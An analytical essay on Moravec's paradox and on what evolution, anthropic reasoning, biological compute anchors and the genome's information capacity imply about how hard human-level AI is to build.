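The results of 2026 also bear on the idea that machines must acquire the old abilities before the new ones. In 2019 Zador wrote that machines could not build a nest, stalk prey or load a dishwasher, and that their language and reasoning fell short of a four-year-old's. He suggested aiming first for the intelligence of a mouse, from which human intelligence might be only a small step. Narayanan similarly suspects that reasoning builds on what animal brains learned over hundreds of millions of years and cannot be learned separately.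 Yet models that still miscount keys on a ring now prove theorems that no person could, and they did not need to see or move like an animal first. They may, however, have acquired some of the older foundation indirectly, by learning from text written by people whose brains have it.

### Other explanations of the pattern

Narayanan, a computer scientist, argues that nobody has ever tested the paradox properly and that it mostly reflects which tasks researchers find interesting. Many tasks, such as noughts and crosses, are easy for both people and machines, and nobody writes papers about them. Others, such as predicting share prices, are hard for both, and serious researchers tend to avoid them. People discuss the tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other.

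Selective discussion of tasks can create the appearance of Moravec's paradox. In a hypothetical set of 400 tasks, 100 are easy for both people and machines, 100 are hard for both, 100 are hard only for people and 100 are hard only for machines. Difficulty for people therefore doesn't predict difficulty for machines. But if researchers discuss all the tasks on which people and machines differ, and only a tenth of each of the other two groups, they will discuss 110 tasks that are hard for people, of which 100, or 91 per cent, are easy for machines. A forum post, *Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic*, makes a similar argument about which tasks come to mind.

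The criticism is strong against the popular version of the paradox, which holds that whatever is hard for people is easy for machines. It is also a good reason to distrust tests like *HumanSightBench* as evidence for that version, since they select questions that people find easy and models find hard. The criticism is weaker against a claim about evolutionary age, because choosing tasks by how interesting they are does not necessarily favour recent abilities over old ones.

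Another possible cause is the amount of available data. People have written an enormous amount of text, including proofs and textbooks, but they have no comparable record of the signals that muscles receive while someone ties a shoelace. This would also explain the awkward case of object recognition, because by 2012 the web had supplied millions of photographs for people to label. Narayanan also points to hardware. Most of the ideas behind the 2012 breakthrough existed in the 1980s, before Moravec published his book, but they needed graphics processors, which AI researchers had only just begun to use.

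Data alone cannot explain AI's ability at chess, since AlphaZero started with none. It could generate its own because the rules determine who has won. Lean provides a similar check in mathematics by accepting or rejecting a proof. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that such checking also allows researchers to trust a proof written by an AI. Narayanan suggests that AI cannot become as good at law as it is at chess, because nobody can give it immediate and accurate verdicts on millions of legal arguments. In January 2026 he also called superhuman AI reasoning a myth. Results since then make that claim hard to defend for mathematics, although they are consistent with his point about feedback.

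These explanations agree about theorems and running, so neither can decide between them. They disagree about some other abilities:

| Ability | If age matters | If data matter | If checking matters | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | early | early | early | reached famous open problems in 2026 |
| Running over rough ground | late | late | late | animals were ahead in 2024 |
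| Naming objects in photographs | late | early | early | breakthrough around 2012 |
| Counting overlapping objects in a picture | late | late | early | still unreliable in late 2026 |
| Legal argument | early | early | late | unsolved in January 2026, in Narayanan's view |

No single column predicts every row correctly, so more than one factor is probably involved. An ability's age gives the wrong prediction for naming objects. Ease of checking gives the wrong prediction for counting overlapping objects, since a count is either right or wrong and so is easy to check. If Narayanan is right about law, age and data both give the wrong prediction there.

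The age of an ability is also connected to how much data exists about it. People write little about how they keep their balance because they do it unconsciously, which on Moravec's account is because the ability is so old. His explanation could therefore be partly right about the cause but wrong about how hard the obstacle is to remove. If the obstacle is a lack of data, engineers can record millions of hours of robots at work instead of waiting for another half a billion years of selection.

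### How to tell the explanations apart

The cleanest test would give an old ability the advantages that mathematics has had, which are plentiful data and easy checking. Su and colleagues say it would take a training experiment to find out whether more data would close the gaps they measured. Counting overlapping objects would suit such an experiment, because a program can draw millions of pictures of bunches of keys and record the exact number of keys in each. Researchers could train models on these pictures, test them on real photographs and compare the amount of training needed with that for a similar skill in text. If counting improved about as quickly, missing data would be a sufficient explanation for the gap. If counting still took vastly more training despite equal data and checking, the case for evolutionary age as the explanation would be much stronger.

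Law can test the checking explanation. If AI systems match good lawyers at open-ended argument before anyone finds a quick way to score such arguments, easy checking was not essential.

To avoid bias in choosing tasks, researchers would need a list compiled for another purpose, such as diaries of how people spend their day. They could draw tasks from it at random and have biologists estimate the age of the abilities involved before any machine attempts the tasks. If the older abilities still proved harder for machines, the selection of interesting tasks could not be the reason.

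## What evolution tells us about how hard intelligence is to build

Natural selection produced human intelligence without any foresight. Some philosophers and engineers conclude that people, who do have foresight, should be able to build something equally intelligent. This argument counts against the search claim because it treats evolution's success as a sign that intelligence is not very hard to find. Its main weakness is that we would see evolution's success however unlikely it was, because nobody would have existed to observe a failure.

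### The argument, premise by premise

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives the argument two premises:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then we can produce AI before long.

It follows that there will be AI within centuries, unless something such as a disaster or a decision not to build it stops people from using their ability to do so. "AI" here means a machine at least as intelligent as an average person. The reason given for the second premise is that people can plan ahead and evolution cannot.

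Chalmers notes that someone could resist the argument by claiming that evolution had supernatural help, needed a history too complicated for anyone to duplicate, or needed an enormous amount of luck. He adds the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises to make the dispute clearer. Someone who thinks evolution was extraordinarily lucky then has to reject the first premise, which looks undeniable without those words.

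Shulman and Bostrom break the argument into smaller steps:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then evolving human intelligence is not extremely hard.
3. If evolving it is not extremely hard, then building it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If building it is not extremely difficult, engineers will probably do it before too long.

The argument that engineers can build intelligence because evolution did needs support from outside biology. Shulman's *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* lists fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as things that are hard for evolution but fairly easy for a modern civilisation. These examples show that engineers sometimes do better than evolution, but not that they will do so with intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom point out that anyone already confident enough in engineers doesn't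 need the evolutionary argument.

In another version of the argument, engineers would rerun evolution on computers, letting simulated creatures vary, compete and reproduce until some are intelligent. This would take less ingenuity, because the engineers would not have to understand intelligence, but they would need enough computing power to repeat the relevant part of evolution's search. Both versions assume that intelligence is not extremely hard to evolve, and its evolution on Earth is much weaker evidence for this than it seems.

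### Why our own existence is poor evidence

Out of a million planets with life, intelligence might appear on half if it evolves easily, but on only one if it takes extraordinary luck. In either case, any creature clever enough to wonder how hard intelligence is to evolve will find that it evolved on its own planet, because no such creature exists on the planets where intelligence never evolved.

By Bayes' rule, the creature should multiply the odds that intelligence evolves easily by

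P(observers find that intelligence evolved on their planet, if it is easy) / P(observers find this, if it is rare)

Both probabilities are 1, so the odds don't change. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because some facts must be true for anyone to observe anything.

Most evolved traits do not have this problem. Shulman compares intelligence with the sonar that bats and dolphins use. Suppose we are unsure whether sonar evolves on 90 per cent of planets with civilisations or on 1 per cent. People could easily have existed on a planet without bats and dolphins, though not on one without intelligence, so finding sonar on Earth multiplies the odds of the first theory over the second by 90.

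### Two rules for reasoning about observers

Philosophers disagree about whether this settles the matter. Shulman and Bostrom explain the dispute with a story in which God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and if tails, a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You know these rules and see that your room number is 10 or lower. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

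Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random member of your reference class, the set of observers you count yourself among. Everyone is in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but only 1 per cent are if it landed tails, so your room number makes heads 100 times as likely as tails.

Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), your existence is also evidence for theories on which more observers exist. Before you know your room number, you should consider tails 100 times as likely as heads, because it would create 100 times as many people. Learning your room number then favours heads by the same factor, so you end up at even odds.

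In the million-planet example, our existence is no evidence about whether intelligence is easy to evolve under SSA, if the reference class is evolved civilisations. Under SIA, our existence multiplies the odds of the easy theory over the rare one by 500,000, because the easy theory predicts 500,000 civilisations and the rare theory predicts one.

Shulman and Bostrom consider an extreme case in which intelligence is so hard to evolve that it appears on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. Even if all other evidence made this hypothesis a trillion trillion times as probable as the alternative that intelligence evolves easily, someone who accepts SIA should be willing to bet ten billion dollars against a cent that the hard hypothesis is false. SIA can make intelligence look only so easy to evolve, because it favours theories that predict many observers in our situation, on an old planet with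 no visible sign of other civilisations. If intelligence always evolved quickly, few civilisations would arise as late as ours.

That is a very strong conclusion to draw from almost no biology. SIA also implies that if there is any chance that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us, we should be certain that it does. Some philosophers accept such results, but the results are a good reason not to rest the case for AI on SIA alone. On SSA, the evidence can't come from facts that observers would find however hard intelligence was to evolve.

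### Intelligence in octopuses and crows

Fairly clever animals evolved more than once. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large brains and good memories, and they use tools. The ancestors of crows separated from ours about 300 million years ago, and a crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line separated from ours about 100 million years ago, are another example.

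The selection effect does not explain why clever octopuses evolved, because people could have evolved on a planet without them. Shulman and Bostrom infer that getting from a simple nervous system to the abilities of a crow probably did not take extraordinary luck. Their inference does not cover how simple nervous systems arose or how intelligence developed beyond that of a crow.

These animals all inherited their basic nervous system from the same early worm. If that system had some rare feature that made large brains possible, every clever animal on Earth would have benefited from the same lucky event. Similarly, eyes evolved in many lineages, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor already had.

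Only the human line has produced a technological civilisation. This might mean that the step from the intelligence of a crow or an ape to that of a human is very hard, or that the first species to take the step prevents others from following. Humans have driven many species to extinction and taken the role of dominant tool-user, so they would be alone even if the step were easy.

A crow's brain may also work in a way that does not scale up to human intelligence, just as a chess engine is no use for other tasks. Even so, these animals are evidence against several ways intelligence could have been hard to evolve.

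### What the timing suggests

The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that intelligence is rare, reasoning mainly from two dates. Earth formed about 4.5 billion years ago, and the ageing Sun will probably make it uninhabitable in about 1.1 billion years, though Carter thought there was more time left. On these figures, people appeared about four-fifths of the way through the habitable period.

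Nobody knows how long evolution would take, on average, to produce intelligence on a planet like Earth. If the average were far shorter than the time such a planet stays habitable, people should have appeared much earlier. An average close to the habitable period would be an odd coincidence, because Carter saw no connection between the speed of evolution and the lifetime of a star. The remaining possibility is that the average is far longer than the habitable period. Intelligence would then be rare, and the few planets that produced it would usually do so late, as Earth did.

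Carter explained the long average by hard steps, meaning necessary steps that each take longer, on average, than the time available. The chance of completing n of them by time t is roughly proportional to tⁿ. For one step, twice the time gives twice the chance. For two steps in a row, it gives four times the chance. Among planets that succeed before a deadline T, the share that succeed by time t is therefore

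(t/T)ⁿ

With t/T at 0.8, this is 80 per cent for one hard step, 21 per cent for seven, about 1 per cent for twenty and two in ten billion for a hundred. The timing therefore fits a handful of hard steps but not hundreds, so luck could have got our ancestors past a few of them but could not have sped up evolution as a whole.

We can learn little about how hard each step was from how long it took. In an example from the economist Robin Hanson that Shulman and Bostrom quote, people have one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and you hear only about those who succeed. Without the time limit, the locks would take an average of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. One successful run might take 0.005, 0.09, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. The three hard locks take similar amounts of time because anyone who was slow at any of them ran out of time. In a successful run, even a lock that takes a million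 years on average would take about as long as these three.

The model limits how many hard steps can be recent. Suppose there were seven, and the last was the appearance of human intelligence. The other six would fall at random over the previous 4.5 billion years, so the chance that even one of them fell in the six million years since our line split from the chimpanzees' is under 1 per cent. Shulman concludes that early hard steps, such as the origin of life or of multicellular bodies, are irrelevant to AI engineers, who already have computers. If few hard steps are recent, there may also be little warning between machines with a chimpanzee's abilities and machines with ours.

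### Were there any hard steps?

In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Mills, Macalady and colleagues question whether the model is needed. Carter had written that it was hard to think of any reason why our arrival should have been greatly delayed, but geologists know of one. For most of Earth's history, the air contained too little oxygen for people to breathe.

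On one account, intelligence took so long to evolve because the planet had to change first, and each major step followed fairly readily once conditions allowed it. Complex cells, the kind that make up animals and plants, probably could not have evolved before about 2.2 billion years ago, when oxygen first became a lasting part of the air. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, people need at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen level, and open fires need about 88 per cent. The atmosphere has reliably contained enough oxygen for people for only about the last 400 million years, or 9 per cent of Earth's history.

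Supporters of hard steps also point out that each of the main candidates seems to have happened only once. The five usual candidates are the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and modern humans. Mills and colleagues offer two explanations that do not require luck. The first lineage to make the step may have taken over the available resources and shut out later ones. Or the step may have happened several times, with all but one lineage dying out and leaving no trace.

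An amoeba called *Paulinella* shows how easily the evidence that an evolutionary step happened more than once could disappear. The ancestors of plants acquired photosynthesis over a billion years ago by taking in bacteria that could already do it, and biologists long thought this had happened only once. *Paulinella* independently did something similar about 100 million years ago, but only three photosynthetic species are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years earlier, we would not know about them.

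Human intelligence may be another case. Other animals also use tools, solve problems and learn from one another, and Neanderthals may have had minds much like ours before they disappeared.

Hanson (2025), in *Life Without Hard Steps?*, grants that each step might have been delayed until conditions were right, but objects that the gaps between the steps are roughly equal to one another and to the remaining habitable time. The hard-steps model predicts this, and without it the match would be a remarkable coincidence. He also thinks something must explain why we see no sign of other civilisations.

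The even spacing is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the model predicts equal gaps only on average. If five steps fall at random, the longest of the four gaps between them averages about eight times the shortest. By Mills and colleagues' dates, the real ratio is only two or three, so the steps are more evenly spaced than chance would usually make them. The match with the remaining habitable time is stronger evidence. Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted the model, and they accept that the rise of oxygen could itself have been lucky. They suggest checking the atmospheres of other Earth-like planets for oxygen, which should be common if there were no hard steps.

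Whether a lack of oxygen or a series of hard steps delayed the evolution of intelligence matters less for AI than for the search for aliens. If a lack of oxygen caused the delay, we can infer little from it about how hard intelligence is to build, because computers don't need oxygen. If hard steps caused it, most of the candidate steps came before nervous systems, and engineers can skip those too. Only a hard step in the design of brains would be a problem for AI, and we can't rule out one or two of those from the timing.

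### Counting evolution's computation

To judge whether engineers could rerun evolution, we need to know how much computation it would take. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. Estimates multiply the number of neurons alive at one time by the operations needed to simulate each neuron for a second, and by the number of seconds of evolution being simulated.

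Shulman and Bostrom began with insects, which have most of the neurons on land. They took 10¹⁹ insects with 10⁵ neurons each, as many as a fruit fly has, which makes 10²⁴ neurons. They multiplied by ten to allow for all other animals. Humans barely affect the total, since before farming there were fewer than ten million people, with under 10¹⁸ neurons among them. A very simple model of a neuron needs about 1,000 operations per second. A billion years is about 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds, so

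10²⁵ neurons × 10³ operations per second × 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds = 3 × 10⁴⁴ operations

The answer depends heavily on the model of the neuron. The most detailed models need about ten million times as many operations as the simple one, and the crudest need up to a thousand times fewer. Shulman and Bostrom gave the total as the speed a computer would need to finish in a year, which they put at 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second. Their inputs give 10³⁴ at the low end, so the printed figure seems to be a thousand times too small. The correction helps their case, because the fastest computer of the time ran at 10¹⁶ operations per second, and a century of growth at the rate they assumed would have brought it to about 10³¹. That reaches the printed low end but falls well short of the corrected one.

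Ajeya Cotra made a similar estimate in a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy on when AI might transform the world. Cotra compared the computation needed to train such an AI with several quantities from biology, called anchors. Epoch AI describes the evolution anchor as all the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons. Nuño Sempere quotes the calculation in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (2022). Cotra assumed that the average ancestor was about as simple as a nematode, a tiny worm, and that 10²¹ such creatures were alive at any time. Each performed 10,000 operations per second, which makes 10²⁵ per second together. Over a billion years, which Cotra rounded to 10¹⁶ seconds, the total is 10⁴¹ operations.

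That is about 3,000 times less than the figure from the simple neuron model, mostly because Cotra assigns each worm so little computation. The best-studied nematode has 302 neurons, so Cotra's 10,000 operations per second is only about 33 per neuron.

In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt used energy to try to check Cotra's total. They converted the sunlight that reaches Earth into operations at the efficiency of a human brain or body, and got upper limits of 6 × 10⁴⁰ and 2 × 10⁴⁰. These limits look too low for that method. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second on 20 watts gets 5 × 10¹³ operations per joule. At that rate, a billion years of sunlight would power more than 10⁴⁷ operations. The draft's limits must therefore be based on far less energy, so they are not a dependable check on Cotra's figure.

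Two other considerations could change the total by much more. Simulated creatures need a simulated world, which takes computation that natural evolution didn't require. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that this world would have to be very realistic, since one designed to reward reasoning might work better than a copy of nature. They also expect engineers to avoid much of natural selection's waste, since it favours traits such as resistance to parasites as well as intelligence. But they could not say whether this would reduce the computation needed by a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵.

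The selection effect applies here too. An estimate of 10⁴¹ operations covers evolution on one planet where intelligence arose. If only one in a million planets with life produces intelligence, an engineer who repeated the process blindly should expect to need about a million runs, or 10⁴⁷ operations.

### One lifetime, and the largest training runs

Cotra's lifetime anchor is far smaller because it counts only the computation in one human brain from birth to the age of 32. At 10¹⁵ operations per second for about 10⁹ seconds, that comes to 10²⁴ operations. Cotra allowed for much more computation than this because engineers' products are often less efficient than nature's. According to CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, the median estimate on this anchor was about 10²⁸ operations, and Cotra gave the anchor a weight of only 5 per cent.

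Today's training runs lie between these two lifetime figures. Scott Alexander reports in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations to train in 2020, and that training computation has since grown by a factor of about 3.6 a year, according to Epoch AI's figures. Extrapolating that growth over six years gives about 2 × 10²⁶ operations for the largest runs of 2026, though the true figure could easily be several times higher.

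| Quantity | Operations |
|---|---|
| Training GPT-3, 2020 | 10²³ |
| One human brain, birth to age 32 | 10²⁴ |
| Largest training runs of 2026, extrapolated | 2 × 10²⁶ |
| Cotra's median on the lifetime anchor | 10²⁸ |
| Cotra's evolution anchor | 10⁴¹ |
| Evolution, from Shulman and Bostrom's simple neurons | 3 × 10⁴⁴ |

The largest AI training runs each use about 200 times as much computation as a human brain does in 32 years, but evolution used about 500 trillion times as much as one of those runs. Even if every estimate is wrong by a factor of a thousand, evolution still used far more.

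Engineers therefore don't need as much computation as evolution used, at least for the abilities that machines already have. Models trained with a minute fraction of it can hold a conversation and write software. Anyone who still thinks AI must repeat evolution's search has to argue that the remaining abilities, such as reliable counting or running over rough ground, are different.

A large complication in this comparison is that the models learned from the writing of people, whose brains had already evolved. Counting the writers' own thinking would not change much, since the hundred billion or so people who have ever lived performed at most about 10³⁵ operations between them, a millionth of Cotra's total for evolution. But there is no fair way to decide how much of the computation that went into evolving their brains should be counted towards the models. Today's models show that engineers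 need not repeat evolution when their models can learn from people, but not how much computation it would take to find intelligence on a planet that had none.

Evolution's total computation is more useful as an upper limit on the compute needed to build intelligence, but that limit is less secure. It holds only if intelligence did not evolve on Earth through extraordinary luck and if simulating the environment takes little compute. Even then, it is too high to rule out much. If the compute used in training runs grew 3.6-fold a year, it would take about 26 years to reach 10⁴¹ operations. Growth is unlikely to stay that fast for that long, because much of it comes from companies spending more each year.

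The amount of computation a human brain does in a lifetime has not been enough for current methods to match human intelligence either. The largest training runs passed 10²⁴ operations several years ago, and no machine can yet do everything a person can.

### Do biological estimates tell engineers anything?

Yudkowsky (2021) argues in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that such figures are almost useless for predicting when AI will arrive. The essay is an imaginary conversation that begins in 1988, when Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI for about 2010. Moravec had estimated that a brain performs 10¹³ operations per second and that supercomputers would match this by 2010. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow.

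According to Yudkowsky, the arrival date of human-level AI depends on the available computing power, what people know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind requires given that knowledge. Moravec could extrapolate only the first of these. Knowledge can enormously change the computing power required, so a figure from biology cannot be used to estimate it. A brain runs on slow, noisy cells and uses about half a million times as much energy as physics requires for its computation. The total computation used by evolution is even less relevant, because no competent engineer would choose evolution's method.

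In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky defends a more modest use of the numbers, as a rough upper limit on AI timelines. If a wasteful method would work with a certain amount of computation, then by the time people can afford that amount, somebody will probably have succeeded with that method or a more efficient one. Better methods can only bring the date forward, so the limit doesn't depend on knowing what they will be. Yudkowsky answers that the wasteful method might never work. He suspected that larger versions of GPT-3's design would stop improving at about the level he expected of GPT-4.

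Events since then have supported parts of both positions. Language models kept improving well past that level, although engineers also changed how they train them, and Alexander finds that no new approach has replaced the one Cotra's forecast relied on. But he now thinks her forecast of even odds of transformative AI by about 2052 was too late. Cotra had expected better methods to make training about 30 per cent more efficient each year, but the figures in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* show efficiency tripling each year. The largest error was therefore about how fast knowledge would grow, which Yudkowsky had said such forecasts could not predict.

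Karnofsky's defence is sound for an upper limit based on a method known to work, and evolution is the only method known to have produced human intelligence from nothing. But the limit is about 10^15 times the computation used in today's largest training runs, which is so loose that it is compatible with human-level AI arriving next year or in fifty years. The amount of training current models need to gain each new ability is much better evidence of how much computation the remaining abilities will take.

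## What DNA encodes and which part of an AI system resembles it

Evolution's search was enormous, but the DNA that parents pass to a child holds no more data than an old compact disc. The inheritance claim is that humans are born with knowledge machines lack, but any knowledge that children inherit through DNA has to fit in that space. This limit also raises the question of which part of an AI system does the job that DNA does in an animal.

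### How much a genome can hold

One copy of the human genome is about 3.1 billion letters long. Biologists call the letters base pairs, because each one sits opposite a partner on the other strand of the DNA molecule, but the partner is predictable and adds no information. Picking one of four letters takes 2 bits, and 8 bits make a byte, so the genome can hold

3.1 billion × 2 ÷ 8 = 775 million bytes

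or 775 megabytes. Nachev, Rees and Frackowiak (2019), in *Lost in translation*, a paper on why brain research has produced so few treatments, make the comparison with a compact disc.

Larger figures for the same genome are also common. Most cells carry two copies, one from each parent, which makes about 1.5 gigabytes. But the copies differ at only about one letter in a thousand, so storing the second takes only a few extra megabytes. A plain text file uses a byte for each letter instead of 2 bits, so one copy takes about 3 gigabytes. Podcaster Dwarkesh Patel probably got his figure of 3 gigabytes this way in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* (2025).

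The useful part of the genome is smaller still. Comparisons between mammals suggest that selection preserves only about a tenth of the human sequence, or some 80 megabytes. Those 80 megabytes encode the liver and the immune system as well as the brain. Adam Marblestone, the neuroscientist Patel was interviewing, pointed out that much of the genome is needed just to make a working cell, as it is in yeast. He could not say how many DNA letters the brain needs.

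### The genomic bottleneck

Zador compares the genome's capacity with the space needed for a complete list of the brain's connections. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with at least 1,000 connections, which makes 10¹⁴ connections. Picking out one target among 10¹¹ neurons takes about 37 bits. The list would therefore need

10¹⁴ connections × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

which is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. For the cortex alone, the folded outer layer of the brain, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, put the list at about 260 terabytes, or 335,000 times the genome's capacity. This gap of five to six orders of magnitude is the genomic bottleneck.

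Some simple animals have genomes large enough to list every connection between their neurons. For the nematode with 302 neurons, a table of every possible connection has 302 × 302 entries and takes up 11 kilobytes at one bit each. The worm's genome has room for about 2,000 such tables, and the wiring is largely the same from one worm to the next.

AI models fall between the genome and the brain in size. The leading companies rarely publish how many weights their models have, but GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion, and some later models that anyone can download have about a trillion.

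| What is stored | Size | Multiple of the human genome |
|---|---|---|
| Table of a nematode's connections | 11 kilobytes | 1/70,000 |
| Human genome, one copy | 775 megabytes | 1 |
| GPT-3, at 2 bytes per weight | 350 gigabytes | 450 |
| Model with a trillion weights, at 2 bytes each | 2 terabytes | 2,600 |
| List of connections in the human cortex | 260 terabytes | 335,000 |

A model's weights hold the results of its training, so their natural counterpart is the connections in an adult brain, which hold the results of a lifetime's learning. The table does not show that a trillion-weight model is 2,600 times as complicated as a person.

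A brain can also store much less information than its number of connections suggests. Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, argued that people must learn nearly all their knowledge, because the genome holds less than a gigabyte and the cortex has more than 100 trillion connections. He later added a correction, noting that 100 trillion connections in a perfectly regular grid would store nothing, but he still thinks the conclusion holds on very cautious assumptions. If each connection stores just one bit, as in an estimate that Nachev and colleagues quote, the gap between genome and cortex shrinks to about 16,000-fold. The genomic bottleneck therefore rules out a genome that lists every connection, but it does not measure how much an adult has learned.

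### How a short sequence grows a brain

The genome can specify rules for wiring neurons instead of listing every connection. For example, the rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" wires a grid of any size. More useful rules depend on molecules on cell surfaces, so that a growing nerve fibre joins cells with one marker and passes by the rest. Rules can also build a small circuit and repeat it many times, as many neuroscientists think happens in the cortex.

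Such rules can be specific enough to produce particular behaviour. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows with tunnels of different length and complexity. Zador reports that young raised by mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. Other abilities combine inherited structure with learning. Young rats start forming a mental map the first time they explore outside the nest, but its contents depend on where they go.

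*The Genomic Code* (Mitchell and Cheney, 2024) argues that "blueprint" is the wrong word for a genome. Each part of a blueprint corresponds to one part of the building, whereas most genes affect several traits and most traits depend on many genes. "Program" is closer, but it suggests explicit steps with a fixed outcome, and even genetically identical animals raised in the same conditions turn out differently. The paper compares the genome to the compressed code inside an autoencoder, a neural network that reduces a picture to a short list of numbers and then expands the numbers into a picture again. If the picture shows a horse, the numbers together make the result look like a horse, though no single number stands for the legs or the mane.

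DNA is useless without a cell, just as the numbers are useless without the part of the network that expands them. A fertilised egg contains proteins that attach to certain stretches of DNA and switch genes on. The way the egg packages its DNA determines which stretches these proteins can reach. As the cells divide, they make new proteins that act on other stretches, so an embryo builds much of its reading machinery as it grows. The genome doesn't have to describe how proteins fold or membranes stretch, because physics determines both. The egg probably adds far less information than the genome, since the mother's DNA encoded the egg's proteins, but the genome's 775 megabytes are enough to specify a person only if there is a working egg to read them.

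Chance and learning supply much of the remaining detail. Nachev and colleagues note that about as many neurons die during normal development as survive, and that the cells' surroundings influence which ones die. Even small circuits vary between individuals. In lobsters, about 30 neurons drive a rhythm in the gut, and different animals produce the same rhythm with different neuron settings.

### A small network that generates a large one

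Shuvaev and colleagues tested whether a compact set of rules can specify a network that works before it has learned anything. They used a large network that performs a task and a small network, standing in for the genome, that generates the large one's weights. Each unit in the large network has a binary label, loosely modelled on the surface molecules that help nerve cells connect to the right cells. For each connection, the small network takes the labels of the two units and outputs the weight between them.

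The training repeats three steps, 500 times in the case of handwritten digits:

1. Train the large network briefly on the task by gradient descent, starting from random weights the first time.
2. Train the small network to reproduce the large network's new weights as closely as it can.
3. Use the small network to generate a fresh set of weights for the large one.

The small network has too few weights to memorise the large one, so it can only reproduce patterns that many connections share. The next round of training starts from those patterns, and many rounds produce large networks that are good at the task and easy to compress.

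For handwritten digits, the large network had 636,010 weights and other adjustable numbers. A small network with 1,973, or 322 times fewer, could generate a large network that recognised 94 per cent of new digits before it had any training of its own. The other task was to sort small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection into ten categories, such as cats and aeroplanes. Guessing would score 10 per cent on either task.

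| Task | Compression | Score before any training | Score of an ordinary network after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

When Shuvaev and colleagues shuffled the generated weights for the digit task, the score fell to chance. So the small network must have captured which units to connect and how strongly, not just the right mix of large and small weights.

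On CIFAR-10, a generated network started at a higher score but then improved at the same rate as an ordinary network that had reached that score by training.

Results on new tasks were mixed. A network generated for digits was slightly slower than a random one at learning to recognise clothes. A network generated for CIFAR-10 learned to read photographs of house numbers as quickly as one that started with a full copy of the trained weights, although the small network that generated it contained 92 times fewer numbers than the copy. When only the first layer came from CIFAR-10, the generated version reached a score of 50 per cent in 3.2 passes through the data, compared with 4.8 for the copied version. But using generated weights for only the last two layers made learning slower than starting with random weights. This is probably because the early layers detect simple features that many pictures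 share, while the last layers are specific to the original categories.

Compression also changed what a simulated cheetah learned. With ordinary training, it often found odd ways to move forward, such as tumbling on its head or sliding along on its back. With networks from the small generator, it ran normally. When Shuvaev and colleagues raised gravity by half, these networks did badly at first but adapted faster than fully trained networks copied into the same conditions. The compression here was only 4.9-fold.

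These results show that compact rules can specify working abilities, but they are weaker evidence about how evolution found such rules. Gradient descent stood in for both evolution and learning. The small network also copied weights that the large one had learned, as if a mouse's experience could rewrite the DNA in its eggs. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that this is biologically unrealistic but expect natural selection to have a similar effect overall.

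The compression figures are also high partly because the large networks were larger than the task required. Barabási, Beynon and colleagues (2023), in *Complex computation from developmental priors*, trained a much simpler network with 7,840 weights to recognise 93 per cent of handwritten digits. Compared with that network, the 1,973 numbers are only a fourfold saving. Even at face value, compression of a few hundred or a few thousand times is far less than the several hundred thousand times that the human cortex would need. The method could compress larger networks more, since the minimum size of the generator grows only with the logarithm of the number of units, but these experiments did not test it on that scale.

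### Compact rules in other experiments

Barabási and colleagues used rules closer to real biology. They placed the units on a grid and gave each gene a centre, with activity that faded with distance. A unit's position determined its mix of active genes, and a table of interactions between genes set the strength of each connection. Training adjusted the genes and the table rather than adjusting the connections directly. The resulting network was specified by about 155 numbers, a 4,000-fold compression, and recognised more than 80 per cent of digits. The Shuvaev method had scored 79 per cent with 1,038-fold compression, so the realistic constraints did not make the rules less efficient, but Barabási and colleagues also used gradient descent.

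Compact rules also did better in one study that did use evolutionary search. *L-System Genetic Encoding for Scalable Neural Network Evolution* (2026) compared two populations of simulated animals that searched for food. After 1,000 generations, animals with growth rules in their genomes collected 2.74 times as much food as those whose genomes listed every weight. In a new environment, they collected 5.82 times as much. Four of the eight runs with listed weights failed completely. This fits the earlier argument about random steps, since a random change is more likely to help when there are fewer numbers to get right.

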